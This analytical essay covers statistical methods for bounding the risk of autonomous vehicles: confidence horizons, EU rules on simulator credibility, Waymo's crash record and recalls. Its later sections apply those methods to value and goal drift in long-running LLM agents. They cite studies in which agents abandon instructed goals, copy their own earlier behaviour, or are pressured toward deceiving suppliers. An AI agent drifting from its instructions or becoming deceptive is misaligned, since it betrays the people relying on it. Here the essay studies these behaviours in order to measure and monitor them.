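A careful assessment before release can be wrong. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples. In a talk, Strigini (2025) illustrated how much such doubts matter. Suppose 90% of newly certified airliner models have at most one accident in 10 million flights, but the other 10% have one in 100. A passenger who boards a new model without knowing which kind it is faces a risk of about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the chance that the certification was mistaken. Making the good models safer would hardly reduce this risk, but a period of flying without accidents would, because a model that crashed once in 100 flights would soon be identified.

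Developers already follow this logic when they start with a few cars and add more as the record grows. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, worked out how fast developers could expand their fleets. They asked how much longer a fleet could operate with, say, a 95% chance of no mishap, rather than trying to show that its death rate was below some limit. They called this length of operation the confidence horizon.

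In the simplest version, the assessor states only the probability that the system has no design fault that could cause a mishap. The method then assumes the worst case for systems that do have such a fault. The resulting horizon is a fixed multiple of the mishap-free operation so far.

| Prior probability of no dangerous design fault | Horizon at 95% confidence, as a multiple of past clean operation |
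|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 88% | 2 |
| 92% | 5 |
| 95% | 100 |

For comparison, an observer with no useful knowledge of the system in Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper could be 95% confident that it would keep running without failure for only about a nineteenth of the time already observed. At the other end of the table, the horizon is long because the assessor was already 95% confident before the system started running.

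With a fixed fleet and a 92% prior, two clean months justify another ten months of driving. A growing fleet reaches its horizon sooner. If a factory adds cars at a constant rate, total driving grows with the square of time, so the total is six times as large once √6, or about 2.45, times as much time has passed. After one clean year, the horizon is about 1.45 years instead of five.

Bishop and colleagues give the example of a vehicle for a controlled site such as a mine. Five pilot vehicles run for 24 months without a mishap. Those 120 vehicle-months give a horizon of 600 more, which five vehicles would take ten years to use up. If the maker starts adding ten vehicles a month, the fleet will use it up in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year keeps the horizon above about 15 months and leaves more time to notice trouble.

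Cars on public roads are a harder case, because hardly anyone would give them a substantial chance of having no dangerous faults. For a short pilot, though, a very low failure rate is nearly as good as having no faults. In Bishop and colleagues' example, the developer is 80% confident, from simulation and other checks, that the car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometres, and it wants a 90% chance of no mishap during the pilot. It can then plan for three times as much driving as the cars have already completed without a mishap. One car drives for a month, three cars for the next month and nine for the month after, making 13 vehicle-months. If none has a mishap, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months.

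This is a sensible use for simulated evidence, because it only has to justify running a handful of cars for a few weeks, and a mistake at that stage would put few people at risk. Bishop and colleagues suggest that developers keep simulating while the fleet drives, which could gradually strengthen the starting assumptions too.

Like the failure-free test, the method requires that neither the vehicle nor its use changes for the worse. A single pilot car also can't sample all the places where a later fleet will drive, and one mishap destroys the confidence. Bishop and colleagues consider this reasonable early on, since a car that should crash once in 100 million kilometres is very unlikely to crash in its first 100,000. A large fleet will eventually have mishaps even if it is acceptably safe, and by then the developer needs ordinary statistics.

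Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, defend a similar approach on engineering grounds. Traditional safety engineering assumes the first unit sold is safe enough and will need no further changes, which may be impossible to show for a system built on machine learning. They would allow deployment while the true level of safety is uncertain, if the expected level is acceptable and feedback from the road quickly reduces the uncertainty. In the meantime, other road users bear a risk they haven't agreed to. The argument is much weaker if the first fleet is large or the developer is slow to act on what it learns.

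### What regulators require

European and UN rules on virtual testing focus on whether the simulator is credible. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of driverless systems for set areas, fixed routes and automated parking. It defines an unreasonable risk as one higher than that of a human-driven vehicle in a comparable service.

The regulation requires physical tests of specific situations. The car must cope with vehicles that cut in at different distances and speeds, and with a vehicle ahead that brakes hard to a standstill. It must also drive over harmless objects, such as a manhole lid, without an emergency stop. The manufacturer must supply documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk in other relevant situations, and that evidence can include virtual tests.

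A manufacturer that relies on virtual tests must produce a "simulation handbook" that explains the simulator's assumptions and limits, compares its results with real measurements, and justifies how large a difference the manufacturer tolerates. The manufacturer must also trace how errors in the input data, settings and model structure affect the results, and add safety margins where the results are uncertain. The assessment then determines the conditions under which the simulator counts as evidence. These credibility rules do not set how many simulated miles are equivalent to a road mile.

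The manufacturer must choose enough comparison scenarios to ensure that the simulator performs the same way outside them, which is particularly hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' example of new software that behaves in an unfamiliar way suggests that no finite set of comparisons can guarantee this. Safety margins can absorb some of the error, but a manufacturer can't calculate a margin for an error it doesn't know about.

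The approval authority assesses the handbook and may run its own physical tests, but it doesn't have to. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) criticises current credibility assessments, including the EU's, for relying largely on what manufacturers report about themselves. This weakness is greatest when a manufacturer buys parts of its simulator from a supplier that can't share its test data. The European Commission has changed some details of the annex since 2022.

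The UN takes a similar approach. Its guidelines recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any use of the simulator beyond the situations compared, according to *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026). *ADS* (2024), a draft from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the vehicle-standards forum, proposed making the guidelines binding provisions for the global rules that the forum approved in June 2026. A separate UN regulation on driver-assistance systems, which leave the driver responsible for the car, has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual ones. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also checks simulation models against physical tests. For some purposes it lets the simulated car perceive its surroundings perfectly, so good results in those simulations are little evidence of how well the sensors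 work.

The EU rules also apply after approval. Manufacturers must report safety-critical events without delay and, within a month, any newly discovered hazard serious enough to require changes to the system. Once a year they must also show that performance on the road is consistent with the assessment made before the cars went on sale.

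## What the road record shows about simulation

The results of the two-setting model depend almost entirely on φ, the assessor's confidence that a car is no more dangerous on the road than in the simulator. Evidence about φ comes from experiments that run the same test in both settings, and from fleets whose developers relied heavily on simulation before release.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator is easier than the road and hides failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't happen in reality. The paper reviews 235 studies, 76% of which tried to reduce the gap between simulation and road. Only 61 measured more than one of the following: what the sensors detect, how the driving system behaves, how the vehicle moves, and how safe the outcome is.

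### Waabi's paired drives

Waabi compares real drives by its self-driving trucks with simulated copies. According to TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, each comparison covers about 20 seconds because no simulator can recreate complex interactions for much longer. Waabi runs many thousands of these comparisons.

Urtasun explained the 99.7% realism score using the example of a truck travelling at 30 metres per second. After the truck has gone 30 metres, the simulator can predict where everything will be to within 10 centimetres, an error of about 0.3%.

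That is close agreement over one second, but if the error grows in proportion to distance, it reaches 2 metres after 20 seconds, more than half the width of an American highway lane. A truck 2 metres further along than predicted makes no difference on an empty road, but it can turn a near miss into a crash when traffic ahead has stopped. An error of one metre in 600 is less than 0.2%, so a run could score above 99.8% even if the simulated truck stopped just short of an obstacle that the real truck hit.

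Urtasun's five published examples are all routine. The truck moves over for a vehicle on the shoulder, takes an exit, passes a slow truck and twice makes room for merging traffic. The scores range from 99.0% to 99.8%. Urtasun argues that Waabi needs simulation because trucks on long, straight highways meet too few dangerous situations by chance. The paired tests include too few of these situations for the same reason.

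The score therefore measures how closely, on average, the simulated truck follows the real one over short stretches of past driving. This is useful because a simulator that failed this test would be no good for predicting anything else. The score doesn't measure how often a crash in the simulator corresponds to a crash on the road. Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at the rival developer Wayve, called the match a strong result but told TTNews that its significance was unclear without technical details. Urtasun described the simulator as a very important part of Waabi's safety evidence, but not the only part.

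### Matched tests elsewhere

NVIDIA researchers also found close agreement in ordinary driving. In the paired drives that *Sim2Val* used, the correlation between simulated and real results was above 0.9 for both the closest distance to another vehicle and the distance from the lane centre. It was this high both at intersections and on 75 stretches of winding road. (A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.)

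Agreement can be much weaker for other measurements. In a separate experiment, the researchers used simple open-loop simulation to predict the results of closed-loop simulation. The correlation was 0.79 for one measure of the average error in the car's path in scenes near long vehicles, but only 0.43 for how often the car came within a second of a collision at intersections. They also tested a four-legged robot, whose errors in simulation barely correlated with its real errors (0.07). *Sim2Val* warns that its method estimates averages and may miss the rare, severe outcomes that matter most for safety.

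To find out whether a simulator predicts failures, researchers have to repeat the simulated failures with a real car. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Fremont, Kim and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test, using a Lincoln saloon, the open-source driving software Apollo, and a detailed virtual copy of a test track in California. The car turned right while a pedestrian dummy stepped out, hesitated and then continued across the road. In 2% of 1,294 simulated variations, the car came too close to the pedestrian. The researchers chose two of these unsafe cases and five safe ones, three of them only marginally safe, and tested them in 23 runs on the track.

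| Result in simulation | Track runs | Safe on the track | Unsafe on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 8 | 3 | 5, including one collision |
| Safe | 15 | 14 | 1 |

The simulator was clearly good at picking out dangerous cases, but the sample is too small to show how often a simulated pass can be trusted. If the runs were independent, up to 28% of simulated passes could be unsafe on the track, at 95% confidence. In the one run that was safe in simulation but unsafe on the track, the car's centre came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

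Some of the disagreement came from the track tests themselves. In five track runs of a single case, the closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres, partly because somebody had to start the dummy by hand. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half-day for about 25 runs, which helps explain why matched studies are so small.

*Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared many more tests in simulation and reality, using a one-sixteenth-scale car on an 11-metre track. Three neural networks drove the car while the researchers degraded its camera images with blur, noise, artificial fog and other effects. In 58% of 285 paired tests, the outcome was equally bad in both settings. It was worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. Of 86 tests that the car passed in the simulator, it failed 25 on the real track.

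With clear images, every network had driven 50 laps without leaving its track, so good agreement in ordinary conditions gave no warning of this. The simulator may not be the only cause, though. The researchers trained one version of each network on simulated images and another on real ones, so the networks differed as well as the settings. The simulator was also a good guide to which real tests to run. If the researchers had repeated only the simulated passes where the network was unusually uncertain, they would have skipped about half of the real tests and still found 21 of the 25 failures.

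Simulators can also produce false alarms. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system three times in each of three settings. The system completed every run in the real world, but in a standard simulator it left the road twice and crashed once. It completed all three runs in a simulator with more realistic images, reconstructed from the real scene. Image quality was enough to change the result, but the experiment didn't include a real-world failure, so it couldn't show whether the more realistic simulator would reproduce one.

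A simulator may get one part of a manoeuvre right for the wrong physical reasons. In *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026), a vehicle reversed its heading in the middle of a stunt. The largest angle between where it pointed and where it was going was about 88 degrees in reality and 85 in simulation, which on its own would suggest that the simulator was very accurate. But the simulated vehicle spun at up to 208 degrees per second, while the real one never exceeded 40.

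Developers often only need to know which software version is better, which is easier to predict than a failure rate. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) ranked six versions of Xiaomi's driving software in a simulator built on a world model. For dangerous lane changes and late braking, the two examples it gives, the ranking matched the one from tests in real vehicles. The correlations were 0.88 and 0.84 in magnitude, but with only six versions, the 95% confidence interval for the stronger one runs from about 0.24 to 0.99. A simulator that reproduced only a tenth of each version's real failures would still rank the versions correctly, so a good ranking doesn't justify using simulated miles to estimate a crash rate.

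### Waymo's crash rate

These experiments are too small to compare rates of serious crashes, but Waymo's fleet is large enough, and its researchers have repeatedly compared its driverless miles with human driving. Over 7.1 million miles, they found 80% fewer crashes with a reported injury, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026). Over 56.7 million miles, they divided the crashes into eleven types and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Over 271.3 million miles through June 2026, Waymo puts the reduction in injury crashes at 82%, from its human benchmark of 3.77 per million miles to about 0.66.

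To build such a benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and adjust for the type of vehicle and road. They then add an estimate of unreported crashes, because Waymo has to report even minor ones. This adjustment matters because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, but it doesn't fully explain Waymo's lower crash rate. If it raises the police count by half, removing it would lower the benchmark to about 2.5 crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would still be 74% lower.

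The most thorough independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which US insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the crash accounts that companies had filed with the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about each crash. This meant they didn't have to estimate unreported human crashes. They counted doubtful cases against Waymo and left out freeways, which its driverless cars didn't yet use.

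There were 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06 in the same areas. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 68% to 89%. Seven other crashes may have caused injuries, and if all seven did, the reduction would be 72%.

Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 3% above it in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just two crashes. Teoh and colleagues had to take the mileage from Waymo, and they couldn't match the human miles by time of day. They also noted that a car with a lower crash rate than human drivers is not necessarily safe, since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

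Driverless cars often travel empty, which makes them look safer in injury statistics. Jang examined 167 of the more serious crashes involving several companies' driverless cars. Someone was hurt in 44% of the crashes when the driverless car carried passengers and 14% when it was empty. The figure for human-driven cars was 66%, and the empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity. This makes the 68% reduction in all reportable crashes a better guide to driving skill than the larger reduction in injuries.

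Other evidence is consistent with better driving. In serious rear-end crashes, the automated car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind, while the ratio for human drivers is one to one. This comparison doesn't depend on mileage figures. Jang's paper on pricing summarises insurance data covering 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than recent human-driven cars with modern safety aids. Because those cars were also recent, Waymo's advantage doesn't come only from comparing new cars with old ones.

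### How much credit simulation deserves

Waymo's low crash rate is strong evidence that its development process works as a whole. It doesn't show which part of the process prevented crashes, because Waymo combines simulation with track tests, supervised driving, staged expansion and remote assistance.

Waymo's use of simulation as a filter makes simulation's contribution even harder to measure. Engineers normally change a version that does badly in the simulator before it reaches the fleet, so the rejected versions have no road record. Those versions might have crashed often, in which case simulation prevented many crashes, or they might have driven as well as the ones Waymo released. Fremont and colleagues could answer this question on a small scale because they re-ran simulated failures on a track, using a dummy as the pedestrian.

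Comparing companies that rely on simulation to different degrees might help, but Teoh and colleagues could calculate a rate only for Waymo, because its competitors publish little or no mileage. A better test would be for a developer to publish the crash rate its simulator predicts for a new release, then compare it with the actual rate on the road. Waymo's comparisons with human drivers don't include such a forecast. Until a developer publishes one, the fleet record is a good reason to trust Waymo's cars but a much weaker reason to set φ near 1 for its simulator.

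### Recalls and repairs

A car can have a low crash rate and still repeatedly make the same mistake in particular situations. Such a mistake can remain after extensive simulated testing because nobody thought to test the situation, the simulator misrepresented it, engineers accepted the wrong response, or a repair passed its tests but didn't work on the road.

Waymo issued at least four recalls in 2026, and in November NHTSA opened an investigation into whether an earlier repair had worked. A recall of driverless cars usually means changing their software or limiting where they may go, and Waymo can do either remotely.

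| Date | Problem | Vehicles | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | Slowing but not stopping for floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Immediate limits on where and when the cars drive, with a final remedy to follow |
| June 2026 | Driving past ramp closures into freeway construction zones | Nearly 3,900 | Temporary driving restrictions |
| November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes and continuing in them | 4,488 | Freeway driving halted, with no final remedy by the end of the month |
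| November 2026 | Failing to stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update, completed on November 6 |
| November 2026 (investigation) | Passing stopped school buses | Nearly 3,000 | Software update in late 2025, before most of the violations |

The flood recall followed an incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which sets out Waymo's account. Waymo restricted the fleet the same day and decided on a recall four days later.

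Waymo's engineers had thought of floods, since the company had published a simulated flooded street in February to demonstrate its World Model. The car's sensors also worked. The failure was in the software's response, which slowed the car for possibly impassable water when it should have stopped it. A more realistic simulation of the flood wouldn't fix that by itself. Somebody has to decide how much water is too much and mark the simulated run as a failure if the car continues.

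The recall report doesn't mention simulation, so it doesn't show whether Waymo had tested this software in simulation on a flooded 40 mph road. If it had, the simulator might have let the car drive through deep water unharmed, which would be a failure of realism as well. Engineers could check by recreating the scene and running the old software. If the simulated car stopped where the real one drove on, or crossed safely where a real car would lose control, the simulator would be at fault.

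The recall over police signals looks more like a failure to imagine the scene in advance. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), it followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer directing traffic, and then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An officer at a junction and an obstructed view are both ordinary, and the danger came from the combination, as with Koopman's worker holding a stop sign. This is only the most natural reading of the recall, since Waymo may have tested similar scenes and missed the timing that led to the collision.

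Closed freeway lanes are harder to explain this way, because Waymo had months of warning. *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (CBS News) reports that the June recall followed incidents in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May. By October, Waymo's cars were driving on freeways again. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to try to pass police who were holding back traffic. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company halted freeway driving nationwide. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

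Waymo had been too confident that its cars could handle closed roads, even if the autumn incidents differed in detail from those in the spring. Its simulated tests may have covered too few layouts of cones, signs and police vehicles, or the simulated cars may have responded to them better than real ones did. Either problem would have led engineers to think the cars were more ready to return than they were.

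The school-bus violations give the clearest reason to doubt a repair. A stopped bus with flashing red lights is a familiar hazard, the legal rule is simple, and engineers can easily simulate the situation. Waymo updated its software in late 2025 to stop its cars from passing such buses, but most of the violations that prompted NHTSA's investigation came afterwards, according to Claims Journal.

The update may still have made some difference. The fleet had driven about 171 million driverless miles by the end of 2025, and at its recent pace it would have added roughly another 180 million by mid-November 2026. More than half of the violations could therefore have come after the update even if it had slightly lowered their rate. But the update didn't eliminate the problem, and NHTSA is now investigating whether it failed. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are also investigating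 a January crash in which a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries.

Checking a repair on the road can take a long time even for a large fleet. Waymo's cars probably drove about 23 million miles in total during the 40 days of closed-lane incidents, or roughly 2 million for each incident. To show with 95% confidence that a repair had made such incidents ten times rarer, the fleet would have to drive 60 million miles without one, by the rule of three, with the same share of freeway driving. That would take about 15 weeks at Waymo's present pace, and it can't begin while the cars are off the freeways. In the meantime, Waymo has to judge the repair by simulation, track tests and supervised driving.

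## Whether value drift behaves like a crash rate

Several specialists in driverless cars think that people who build other kinds of AI should study those cars. Missy Cummings argued in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (2023) that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses from past data, so both need regular maintenance and fail in ways that are hard to predict. Koopman went further in an interview, the Center for Auto Safety's *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, and said that the lessons of robotaxis apply to anything with AI in it.

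Cummings also wrote about "model drift", in which the world changes and the software stays the same. In March 2023, for example, a driverless Cruise car hit the back of an articulated bus because its software had assumed the dimensions of an ordinary one. A fleet that moves to a city with unfamiliar buses could have the same problem. Value drift is different because the agent itself changes, even if its job and the people it deals with do not.

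AI safety researchers have also borrowed from driving. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) illustrates empirical testing with a car that drives a million miles without its test driver stepping in. The car's failure rate is then probably below one in a million miles. (By the failure-free formula, "probably" means 63% confidence here, and 95% would take three million miles.) The paper adds that the result holds only in the same operating domain, and might stop holding if people began to drive more aggressively around such cars. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), which covers documented arguments that a system is safe enough, cites Koopman's work on such arguments for autonomous vehicles. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that testing alone can't justify very high confidence, and that engineers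 must also understand how the critical components work.

Nobody seems to have published an analysis of whether the mileage statistics apply to value drift. The answer depends mainly on whether developers can add up the experience of many agents like the miles of many cars.

### Why a fleet's miles add up

Chambers (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes a mailing-list exchange about Kalra and Paddock's imaginary fleet, which would need 400 years to drive 8.8 billion miles. Derek Jones, who writes about software engineering, called that figure silly and asked why the fleet had only a hundred cars. If 100,000 cars each drove an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking how to judge a car before allowing it to operate on a large scale.

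Jones's arithmetic is right, but it assumes that every mile is equally informative, whichever car drives it and whether it is driven in the first week or the fiftieth. Earlier in the exchange, Koopman (2025) and Strigini both noted that such assumptions are normally false, especially because of software updates. Strigini still found the RAND calculation useful, because a claim that fails even under such favourable assumptions is clearly too optimistic.

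The assumption is close to true for cars between updates. Waymo gathers data from the whole fleet, retrains its models centrally, and checks the result in simulation and against its safety framework. It updates its maps continuously, but that shouldn't make one car drive differently from the next. A thousand cars running the same release for a day therefore provide about as much evidence as one car running it for a thousand days, if they meet the same mix of conditions.

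An agent with a memory, by contrast, changes its own software a little every time it writes a note, and usually nobody reviews the change. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested models on the same tasks with no memories, neutral memories or biased memories, and checked whether important settings in their tool calls got worse. Neutral memories did little harm, but biased memories made the settings worse in every model tested, even when only a small fraction of the retrieved memories were biased.

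An agent doesn't necessarily get worse as its memory fills up. But after a month with different suppliers, two copies of the timber agent differ from each other and from how they were on their first day. A developer can manage the differences between copies by testing a large sample of them. Changes over time are harder to deal with, because tests on new agents don't show how agents behave after long use.

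### A thousand agents for thirty days

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies of the timber agent for 30 days each and none of them drifts. The trial covers 30,000 agent-days. By the rule of three, the developer can be 95% confident that the chance of drift is below 3/30,000, or 1 in 10,000, per day. If that rate stays constant, the chance that an agent drifts within 180 days is at most

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^180, or about 1.8%.

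Now suppose that no agent can drift until it has collected 60 days of notes, and that each agent then has a 1% chance of drifting every day. No agent would drift during the 30-day trial, but about 70% of them (1 − 0.99^120) would have drifted by day 180. Even if the trial had a million agents, none would drift in 30 days, and the same calculation would put the six-month risk below 0.002%.

Statisticians describe this with a hazard, hₜ, which is the chance that an agent that hasn't drifted before day t drifts on that day. The chance of drift by day 180 is

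1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h₁₈₀).

A 30-day trial is evidence about the first 30 of these terms. The other 150 come from the constant-rate assumption.

The assumption has some support for AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, looked at how often agents completed 170 tasks, mostly in software and research, that took people different lengths of time. A constant chance of failure for each minute a task takes a person fitted the results roughly as well as a more complicated curve. On this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, and the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time should be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. For the best agent in the data, they were about a quarter as long (15 minutes against 59), which is within the margin of error of the prediction.

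But Ord was studying failure at separate tasks, and each attempt started afresh. A constant hazard would mean that an agent's chance of failing in the next minute doesn't depend on how far it has got, which Ord thought would be surprising in a reasoning agent. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites some evidence against a constant hazard, from a coding agent built on the now old GPT-4. The agent's edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit.

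The hazard can also fall. Suppose a tenth of the agents work with suppliers who constantly tempt them to deceive, and these agents have a 5% chance of drifting each day, while the rest never drift. In a 30-day trial of 1,000 agents, about 79 would drift. A developer who assumed a constant rate would predict that 39% of agents drift by day 180, but only 10% would, because most of the vulnerable agents have already drifted by day 30. Ord raises the same possibility about task failures, where a mixture of easy and hard tasks can make the overall hazard seem to decline. Predictions from a short trial can therefore be too high or too low, and a developer can't tell which from the first 30 days alone.

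### Counting whole runs

The failure-free formula still works if the developer changes the unit from agent-days to full-length runs. Each run lasts 180 days and counts as a failure if the agent drifts at any point, whether the hazard rises, falls or jumps along the way. If the chance of drift in a run is 1%, the chance that 299 independent runs all finish without drift is 0.99^299, or just under 5%. So if all 299 do, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the six-month risk is at most 1%.

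Full-length runs needn't take more computing than the first trial. The 30,000 agent-days used for 1,000 short runs would be enough for about 167 full-length ones. If all 167 were clean, they would bound the six-month risk at 1.8%, the same figure as before but without any assumption about days 31 to 180. The trial would take the developer longer, since adding more copies can't shorten a 180-day run. A laboratory can shorten it by cutting out the waiting between negotiations, as long as the compressed run affects the agent as the real six months would.

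The runs also have to be independent. If 299 copies all faced the same ten scripted sets of suppliers, and drift depended mostly on the script, the laboratory would have closer to ten independent runs than 299. Ten runs without drift only bound the risk at 26%.

Runs that stop early still provide useful data. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients leave a trial before it ends. The researchers recorded the step at which each agent first made a "claim", which ended its episode. They treated agents that had made no claim by step 20 as censored, meaning that those agents lasted at least that long but their later behavior is unknown. The statistical model allows the hazard to differ at every step. A drift study could use the same method to combine agents with 30, 90 and 180 days of experience,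 but its estimate for day 150 would still depend entirely on the agents that reached day 150.

A developer could instead make the agents more like cars by wiping their memories every 30 days. The thousand clean short runs bound the risk in any 30-day period at 0.3%, so the bound over six consecutive periods is again about 1.8%. But each agent would lose everything useful it had learned about its suppliers, and the suppliers would still remember how to handle the agent.

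Catching drift and reversing it is a less drastic option. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives a simple model in which a sound agent has a 3% chance of going wrong at each step, and one that has gone wrong has a 5% chance per step of failing permanently. If agents never recover, about one in ten is still running after 100 steps. If those that have gone wrong have a 25% chance of recovering at each step, about six in ten are still running. The rates are invented, but the model suggests that good monitoring could matter as much as a low rate of going wrong.

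### Early and later agents as two settings

The 30-day trial still deserves some credit. The two-setting model that Zhao and colleagues built for new cities and software versions can be applied here, with the agent's first 30 days as setting A and the remaining 150 as setting B. Then φ is the assessor's confidence that the agent is no more likely to drift on a later day than on an early one. An assessor who worries that the agent's notes will gradually pull it away from its instructions would set φ low.

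Suppose the assessor is 90% confident, before any testing, that the early agent's risk of drift is at most one in a million per day. After 30,000 clean early agent-days, the assessor wants 95% confidence that the later agent's risk is below 1 in 10,000 per day. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, the developer then needs this much clean experience from later agents:

| φ | Clean later agent-days needed |
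|---|---|
| 0.99 | None |
| 0.9 | About 9,500 |
| 0.8 | About 17,600 |
| 0.5 | About 32,400 |
| 0.1 or less | No amount is enough |

As with simulated miles, even a large number of clean early days can't make up for a small doubt about the comparison. The calculation also understates the testing needed, because it treats all the later days as a single setting with a constant rate. At φ = 0.8, a thousand agents could supply the 17,600 agent-days by day 48, before the drift in the earlier example had begun. Ruling out that kind of drift requires following agents to day 180. About 118 agents followed that long would supply the required agent-days, compared with about 200 if the developer had no prior beliefs to draw on. Good evidence about young agents can therefore reduce the number of full-length runs needed, but it can't replace them unless φ is very close to 1.

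### What counts as drift

The best evidence about φ would be experiments that measure whether agents drift more the longer they run. Researchers would first have to decide what counts as drift, which is much harder than deciding what counts as a crash. A crash happens at a definite moment, and the police and insurers keep records. People still argue about which crashes to include, and Koopman warns that the human crash rate varies a great deal and that companies have an incentive to pick a flattering baseline, but these disputes are about which of several measured rates to use.

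Researchers disagree about what drift is. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* attributes it to biases that build up in memory. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the same term, goal drift, for an agent that lets a temporary subgoal take over from the overall goal. In one of its examples, an agent that checks other agents' work rejects good results because it gives too much weight to its own job of being strict. That wastes effort, but few people would call it a change of values.

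*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) argues that drift is at least two failures. In commitment drift, the goal has dropped out of the text the model is working from. In binding drift, the goal is still there, but the model has lost track of what it refers to. A timber agent with commitment drift no longer has its instruction to be honest in that text, while one with binding drift might apply a rule about one supplier to another. The two need different repairs, and a single drift score doesn't show which has occurred.

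The definition of drift can also change the measured rate. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) gave simulated personas a set of values and measured drift as the shift between a persona's first two conversations and its whole history. Depending on the model, 1.9% to 6.4% of personas drifted under a strict standard, and 0.8% to 2.4% under a lenient one. A developer trying to show a risk below 1% could pass or fail depending on the standard alone.

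A measure of value drift also has to account for recovery. Suppose an agent pursues the wrong goal for the first 10 steps of a 30-step test and then corrects itself completely. A cumulative score would count a third of its actions as wrong, while a score based on its final state would show no drift. The final-state score seems closer to what matters for value drift, which is lasting change, but using it requires deciding how long a change must persist to count as lasting.

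Detection errors also matter. If the testers' method misses half of all cases of drift, 299 runs with no detected drift only put an upper bound of 2% on the true risk.

Value drift also has no human benchmark. Kalra and Paddock could ask whether a car was safer than a human driver because the US government counts road deaths, but nobody publishes the rate at which honest purchasing managers become dishonest over six months. Somebody therefore has to choose the limit, such as the 1% in the example above. With 10,000 timber agents at work, that limit would allow about 100 to drift in half a year, which might be tolerable for buying timber but not for running a power station.

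### Whether longer runs drift more

The most direct experiments measure goal drift, in which an agent departs from a goal in its instructions. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund that traded in quarterly steps. The instructions told the agent to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but to pursue profit first until the fund reached a certain size. The researchers then checked over ten quarters whether the agent returned to its original goal. They varied the length of the profit phase up to 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and ran every version with 20 random seeds.

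Drift was scored from 0 to 1. If an undisturbed agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission companies and the tested agent put in 60%, the score was 0.2. A separate score measured how far the agent failed to sell the high-emission shares it had bought earlier.

All four models drifted more after longer profit phases. GPT-4o mini had already drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. Its purchases showed no drift in 240 runs, and it was only slightly slow to sell old shares in the hardest conditions. But the longest phase had just 20 runs in each setting. If none of those 20 runs shows drift, the rule for full-length runs excludes only a risk above 14%.

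Arike and colleagues also investigated why length mattered. When they replaced the profit phase with one repeated token, which kept the text the same length but removed the trading, most models drifted much less. When they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. They concluded that agents tend to copy the pattern of their own earlier behaviour, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

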